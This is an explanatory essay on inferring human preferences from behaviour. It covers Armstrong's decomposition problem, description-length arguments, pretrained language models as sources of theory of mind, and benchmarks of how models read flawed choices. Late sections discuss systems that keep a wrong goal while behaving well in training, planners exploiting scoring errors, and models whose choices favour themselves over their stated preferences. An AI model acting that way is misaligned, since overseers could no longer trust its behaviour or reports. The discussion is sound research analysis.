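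Reading a program requires knowing what its parts mean, and the table makes this look easy by giving them helpful names. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers an Alice who folds because Bob looks confident. The same calculation fits both an Alice who thinks Bob has a strong hand and wants to save her money, and an Alice who thinks he is bluffing and wants to lose.

If Alice's estimate moves in the right direction each time Bob shows his cards, it is probably an estimate of his hand. But her model of Bob doesn't have to improve with experience to count as an attempt to understand him. Armstrong also imagines Alice playing Codenames, a game in which she has to guess which word Bob is hinting at. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but her model of his associations leads her to guess "New York", and the model gets worse with every round. On this evidence alone,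 she might be trying to lose. If the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, however, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

A real brain comes with no names to start from. The commenter who had questioned whether people's methods could be identified pointed out that when one person models another, the first person's brain contains a small copy of the second's wants, and a system would have to know that these belong to somebody else. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do this kind of analysis within ten years, but still considered it the most promising approach to learning values.

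### Labelled goals and explicit axioms

Examples labelled with the true reward, as in Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised reward inference, show directly how goals relate to behaviour, but someone must know the true reward to label them. Even modest labels include a judgement. For example, Milliken and Hollinger (2017), cited by Schwarzer and colleagues, estimated drivers' skill by taking it as known that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

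Economists usually start instead from the axiom that people's choices maximise an expected reward given their beliefs. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what Danish car buyers want from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They then calculated that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Danish taxes had varied too little in the past to predict this without a model of preferences. But "better off" is judged by the preferences inferred using the axiom, so a car that somebody bought on impulse and regretted counts as a car they wanted.

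A more forgiving axiom is that people make the best use of limited thinking power in the kinds of environment they evolved in. Many biases might then be sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could provide assumptions about planners, but that it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also object that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

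Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, measured by the person's original reward function. A manipulative advertisement is a mild case, and coercive brain surgery is an extreme one.

Being unsure what somebody wants is not enough to stop a system from doing this. Suppose Boris will get 40 units of what he wants if he is left alone. A system could change him so that he also presses a button all day, which would leave him with 39.5 of those units. The system gives 99 per cent probability to his original reward function and 1 per cent to a strange one, which also gives 40 units if he is left alone but gives 100 if he is changed. The expected reward from changing him is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.5 ≈ 40.1, slightly more than the 40 from leaving him alone.

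The regret definition would count this as an override only if the changed Boris loses a lot by his original reward function, and half a unit may not be enough. It also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational counts as an override. Nobody can calculate regret before choosing a reward function, so the definition can restrict how a system treats Boris but can't reveal what he wants.

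### Two bits and the near-copies

Armstrong doesn't worry much about the three standard degenerate decompositions, because he thinks two bits of information are enough to exclude them. Two bits can pick one item out of four, here the intended decomposition and its three rivals. In Dora's case, one short axiom excludes all three, namely that some but not all of her choices are mistakes. If she wants nothing or wants her routine, she makes no mistakes, and if she hates her routine, she makes only mistakes. The axiom leaves "wants to work" and "hates work". She makes exactly one mistake a day in each, so assuming that people are right more often than wrong would not help us choose between them.

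The greater problem is that other decompositions, nearly as degenerate, also satisfy the axiom. For example, Dora might hate her routine in hot weather and want nothing in cold weather. If ten yes-or-no facts describe her circumstances, there are 60 ways to use one fact to switch between two of the three degenerate accounts, and 40 of them satisfy the axiom. With two facts, 2,520 do. Each takes only a few more bits to describe than the accounts it mixes. Designers can add information to exclude these, but others will remain. Armstrong says that by the time designers have excluded them all, they have essentially defined the right decomposition by hand.

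Specifying the intended decomposition may take only 20 bits if it is among the million shortest, or perhaps 10,000 bits if Conjecture 9 is true. Either way, the designers must already know which decomposition is right.

### One person's preferences as a sum

By September 2019, Armstrong had written a research agenda for turning a person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people build in the right assumptions and leave most of the inference to the AI.

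Armstrong's main normative assumption is that preferences are comparisons people make within their own mental models. He acknowledges that this is a choice and that no fact about the world requires it. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels. People have only a few of these in mind at any moment, so his system would also include the answers they would give to simple hypothetical questions, chosen so as not to change their views. It would give less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations.

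Machine learning would then group similar partial preferences and extend them to cases the person has never considered. The system would put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, can change the weights. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the process as starting at the highest level of meta-preferences and working down, updating the procedure after each level.

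Suppose Clara has two thoughts when she opens her app: pizza would be easy (weight 5), and it would be nice to eat something different (weight 3). Pizza wins on these weights. But she also doesn't want an app to decide what she eats. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the first thought, curry wins by 3 to 2.5. The agenda thus applies an aggregation rule within each person. It leaves out adding different people's utilities, which Armstrong treats as a separate problem with several possible answers.

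One critic said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this. He gave his approach a little over a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

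Armstrong later applied the procedure to a simple imaginary agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which led him to suspect that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. By 2022 he had left the Future of Humanity Institute for Aligned AI, where he worked on extending concepts to situations where they no longer clearly apply. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system rewarded for "happy" pictures should detect when faces and words stop matching, and treat both the expression and the word as possible goals.

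In the interview, he says that people's values are clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. He says that starting from basic preferences and starting from meta-preferences are two of several options, and that nobody knows which will work better. He sees this as more a question for experiments than for theory.

### How short could the assumptions be?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of assumptions about the planner and the reward function will let a system infer the rest from data. Noisy rationality is a very short assumption that does produce an answer, but for Boris and the gym the answer was wrong. A sentence such as "preferences are the comparisons in a person's mental models" is also short, but like Oesterheld's formula, it is short because it leaves terms undefined. Somebody would still have to define "comparison", "mental model" and "a person's"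 in terms of neurons.

Armstrong gave a reason for optimism in the AXRP interview. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that best fits its training is to produce more such videos. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that for an AI with a good model of the world, the next best fit would be close to making real people happy. Ruling out the goal of producing videos might then be most of what is needed, at least while the world stays similar to the one in the videos. This is more hopeful than his remark about near-copies, but nobody has tested either claim on a full record of a person's behaviour.

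Nobody has written down a set of assumptions that is known to pick out an acceptable decomposition for even one real person. The only sure upper limit on the length of such a set is the length of the decomposition itself, because designers could in principle write the decomposition out in full.

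## Do pretrained language models change where the complexity sits?

Nobody has listed the assumptions people use to tell goals from mistakes, but people have written about both for centuries, in novels, diaries, court records and advice columns. Developers pretrain language models on huge collections of such text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. If the weights contain a usable version of human theory of mind, designers may need only a short instruction to use it.

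### Counting with the weights supplied

Write θ for the weights. If we supply them free along with the preference data D, the construction behind the length inequality gives

K(u | D, θ) ≤ K(f) + K(M | D, θ) + c

As before, u is the final ranking, f is the aggregation rule, and M is the rationality model. The key term is K(M | D, θ), the part of the rationality model that comes from neither the data nor the weights.

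A program could give a language model Clara's orders and messages with the instruction "Judge which of her orders were mistakes, then score each dish by what she really wants." The instruction is 87 characters, or 609 bits. Adding a rule of about 400 bits for combining people's scores brings the written specification to about 1,000 bits. If the model is good enough, this covers habits, moods and excuses, which noisy rationality leaves out.

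A pretrained language model makes the total specification much longer. Olmo3 7B, an open model, has about seven billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 112 billion bits, about five million times as many as the dinner survey. Most of those bits have nothing to do with Clara, since the weights also encode grammar, geography and French. A training process, not a designer, computed the weights from 23.7 terabytes of text, so they belong with the observed part of the specification, although people chose the text.

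### Measuring how short the instruction can be

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate this in terms of description length. A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a scoring function that grades the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average:

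C(T at δ) = smallest length of a program P with score(P) ≥ δ

The conditional version, C(T at δ | θ), lets the program use the weights without counting their length. The hypothesis is that a short program with access to the weights is enough for many complex tasks.

No procedure can compute these quantities exactly, so the researchers looked for short working programs, whose lengths give upper bounds. They counted the bits in a Python script and in any data or extra weights it loads, but treated standard software libraries as part of the machine. Some programs put worked examples in the model's prompt, some trained the model further on a few examples, and some added a small set of new weights. The researchers compressed the examples with the language model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits.

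They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. The tasks were grade-school maths problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions that a script can check, such as using only lowercase letters. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the maths problems. These are some of the programs that improved on the unadapted models (BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, out of 100):

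| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3 7B | Maths | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4% |

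If the first program worked by prompting, as the shortest programs mostly did, the script took up 3,704 of its bits and the compressed prompt only 654. The last program is about as long as SmolLM3, whose three billion weights at 16 bits each come to roughly 50 billion bits. The researchers needed a program long enough to replace every weight in that model to get the best score from it.

The researchers repeated the measurements after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. SmolLM3's best maths score rose to 82.8 per cent. For both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kB) made little further difference, and the paper's conclusion puts the length needed for high performance at less than a kilobyte. The program could be shorter because post-training had put more of the necessary information into the weights.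 Olmo3's post-training data came to about 180 gigabytes and included material from both the maths and the instruction tasks, which the researchers say could explain part of the drop in program length.

### From grade-school maths to what Clara wants

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also prove an inequality of the same form as the one for aggregation rules:

C(T at δ) ≤ C(T at δ | θ) + K(θ) + constant

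If no short program can solve a task alone, but a 4,358-bit program can solve it using pretrained weights, the weights must supply the rest of the complexity. The argument about simple rules predicts this shift. The study does not measure how large it is, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that solves grade-school maths without a model. With random weights instead of the pretrained ones, the best program found for Olmo3 7B solved 1.1 per cent of the problems. The search did not find the best possible program, since one containing all the pretrained weights would have done far better.

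The scoring function makes it harder to extend the result from maths to human preferences. A script can grade a maths answer by comparing two numbers. To grade an account of Clara, it would have to identify which of her orders were mistakes, which is what the rationality model was meant to do. The program lengths in the study exclude the scoring function and the work of finding the program, for which the researchers had up to 395,000 maths examples. A 609-bit instruction about Clara may work very well, but nobody can confirm this as they can for maths.

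An approximate answer may also be worth less for values than for maths. Going from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent in maths took about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not improve substantially on that. A maths tutor who is right 78 per cent of the time is still somewhat useful. If value is as fragile as Arbital suggests, the last few per cent could matter more than all the rest, and they may take the most bits to specify.

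### Do the impossibility results still apply?

Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions still hold when the program is given a language model's weights. The lines of Python that turn one account of Dora into another work equally well in a program that can call the model, so the degenerate accounts are still within 546 bits of the shortest. The negated account is even closer, because we can request the opposite scores by changing "wants" to "hates" in the instruction about Clara, which keeps the instruction the same length.

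A preference for simplicity can't choose between those two instructions, but any designer who speaks English can, and the choice takes one bit. Writing out the meaning of "wants" might take thousands more, but the model's weights already supply it. A language model therefore does not refute the theorems, which concern what follows from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it lets a designer add the missing assumptions with little further specification.

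Training on text could supply these assumptions, even though writing is also behaviour. Whether people would accept an account of someone as fair is a question about how people behave, so a good enough predictor of human judgements can answer it. Designers then have to add only one very short normative assumption, that these judgements are the right ones to use.

This argument seems right, but it doesn't settle whose judgements the model would predict. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in the 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, and a training set contains both kinds of explanation in unequal amounts. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examines how a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had only been pretrained summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The model's summary of Australia's firearms policy recast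 the policy as a threat to liberty. That model is long out of date, but the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained also kept leanings from pretraining.

A designer can ask for the judgement of a particular group, or for a weighted mixture, but must then choose again who counts. What people say they value when asked also differs from what they would value after long reflection, and text is much better evidence of the first.

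### How well do language models read flawed behaviour?

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compares five language models with people on two tasks. In the first, the models predicted choices between gambles in 9,831 problems with recorded human choices. A perfectly rational player, in the simplest sense, picks the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

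The second task was the reverse, inferring preferences from choices. Participants in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, taking one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

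The second task is more relevant to identifying the intended decomposition, because the aim there is to agree with people's judgements. But people's rankings in this experiment were very close to those of a model that treats the chooser as almost perfectly rational. A language model that has learned to treat choosers this way could read a mistake as a preference, and people who checked its answer might well agree with it. The items were also abstract, so nobody had the kind of background knowledge that lets Dora's friends see that she is tired.

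Somewhat newer models show a similar tendency. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes an experiment that tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to a target that depends on everyone's picks. The models overestimated how rational and strategically sophisticated human players are.

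In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer when a person's choices fit two explanations. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values having a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors.

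In the benchmark, a model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The preferred option always combined the same value with the same superficial feature, for example avoiding harm and formal language. The model then had to predict a choice between one option that had only the value and another that had only the feature. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

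Both explanations fitted all of the user's choices, so the result shows what the models fall back on when behaviour leaves a question open. They mostly fell back on the superficial feature. Explicitly telling them to go by the underlying value made them do so more often, but still less than half the time. This is some evidence against the idea that a short instruction is enough to bring out the right assumptions. However, the benchmark assumes that the value is the right answer. The researchers confirmed that people can tell deep values from shallow preferences, but that doesn't by itself show which one a given user was going by, since some people do just want formal language.

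Results are better when the person is trying to communicate. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), an artificial agent had to infer its human partner's intention from instructions and then plan how to help. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as human participants, some of whom misunderstood the intention entirely. An agent built on the smaller Gemma 3 27B did worse. The examples greatly improved GPT-4o's performance, which fits the finding that a little extra text can bring out abilities already in the weights.

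Other researchers keep an explicit model of the person and use a language model to fill it in. To infer a motive from an action, an observer has to consider what else the person could have done, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to generate these alternatives. *AutoToM* (2025) goes further and automates the choice of which beliefs, goals and observations to include, revising the model of the person as needed. It then uses Bayes' theorem to infer mental states from behaviour. Because the rationality model is explicit, a designer can check whether it allows for habit or forgetfulness. If it doesn't, the inference will go wrong in the same way as with Boris and the gym.

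None of the tests described here quite covers the most important case, in which a model reads a long record of someone whose goal the researchers know and whose mistakes are systematic. A real person's goal is hard to establish independently. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which tries to correct preference training for biases in people's answers, assumes that people have true preferences and that their answers may hide them when a bias is likely. That assumption is sensible but normative, and no amount of feedback could confirm it.

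### Stating a judgement and being guided by it

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of the problem it would solve if a language model could give an excellent account of what anyone wants. The dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for their mother to get far away from the centre of a burning building. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish. To rule this out, the wish must also mention her health, and then everything else the person cares about.

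Some researchers argue that language models have made it much easier to specify a value function. A chatbot can answer that the mother should survive without being given that rule, and it can state which outcomes are better in a form that another program can use. Designers can now call a model instead of writing the function themselves, with about the fidelity of an average person's judgement. These researchers don't claim that this makes an AI care about the answers.

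In a note he later added to the essay, Yudkowsky replies that he never expected advanced AI to have trouble predicting human values. His point was about the complexity of the goal the AI must have. Training corrects a false prediction because the next observation contradicts it. But a system with the wrong goal may behave well throughout training, in which case training doesn't correct the goal. On this view, complexity still matters even if the AI understands people perfectly, because training is less likely to produce a complicated goal.

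One critic pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a very short instruction. That doesn't mean the answers would keep a powerful system safe. The comparison is a little unfair, since a system can consult a language model at every step and give it the full context, which nobody could do over the phone. But it does show that counting the bits in an instruction doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

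Description length provides another argument for Yudkowsky's side. Good pretrained weights shorten the description of every goal, including the wrong ones. With invented numbers, serving people might take 10,000 bits to describe from scratch, and getting high ratings from them 9,960. Given the weights, those lengths might fall to 100 and 60. The gap is 40 bits in both cases, so a simplicity prior would still favour getting high ratings by about a trillion to one. Nobody knows the real lengths or even which goal is shorter, and it is uncertain how closely neural network training follows such a prior.

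It is also hard to separate knowing from being guided. A chatbot that accurately predicts what a helpful assistant would write is, in practice, helping. The distinction becomes clearer when a system acts over a long period, or when a separate planner searches for the outcome the language model scores highest. The planner is designed to be guided by those scores, but it may find outcomes that score well only because of errors in the model.

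Some evidence suggests that language models' choices can differ from the preferences they state. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model of preferences to language models' answers to direct questions, then used it to predict their choices in games with a partner. In every game, every language model earned more money from its actual choices than its answers implied. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot, the answers of Muse and Qwen suggested a fairly balanced division, but their choices gave them high payoffs and their partners low ones. Preferences inferred from the games showed almost no altruism.

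These preferences are the language models' own, not their account of what people want, so the finding is only indirect evidence in the dispute. It may also have more to do with games than with selfishness, because a system that has read a great deal about games could assume that the aim is to win. Telling these explanations apart requires splitting a language model's behaviour into goals and mistakes, and Theorem 1 applies to its policy as much as to Dora's. Researchers can read all of a language model's weights, but, as with Alice's poker program, they would need to know what the parts mean.
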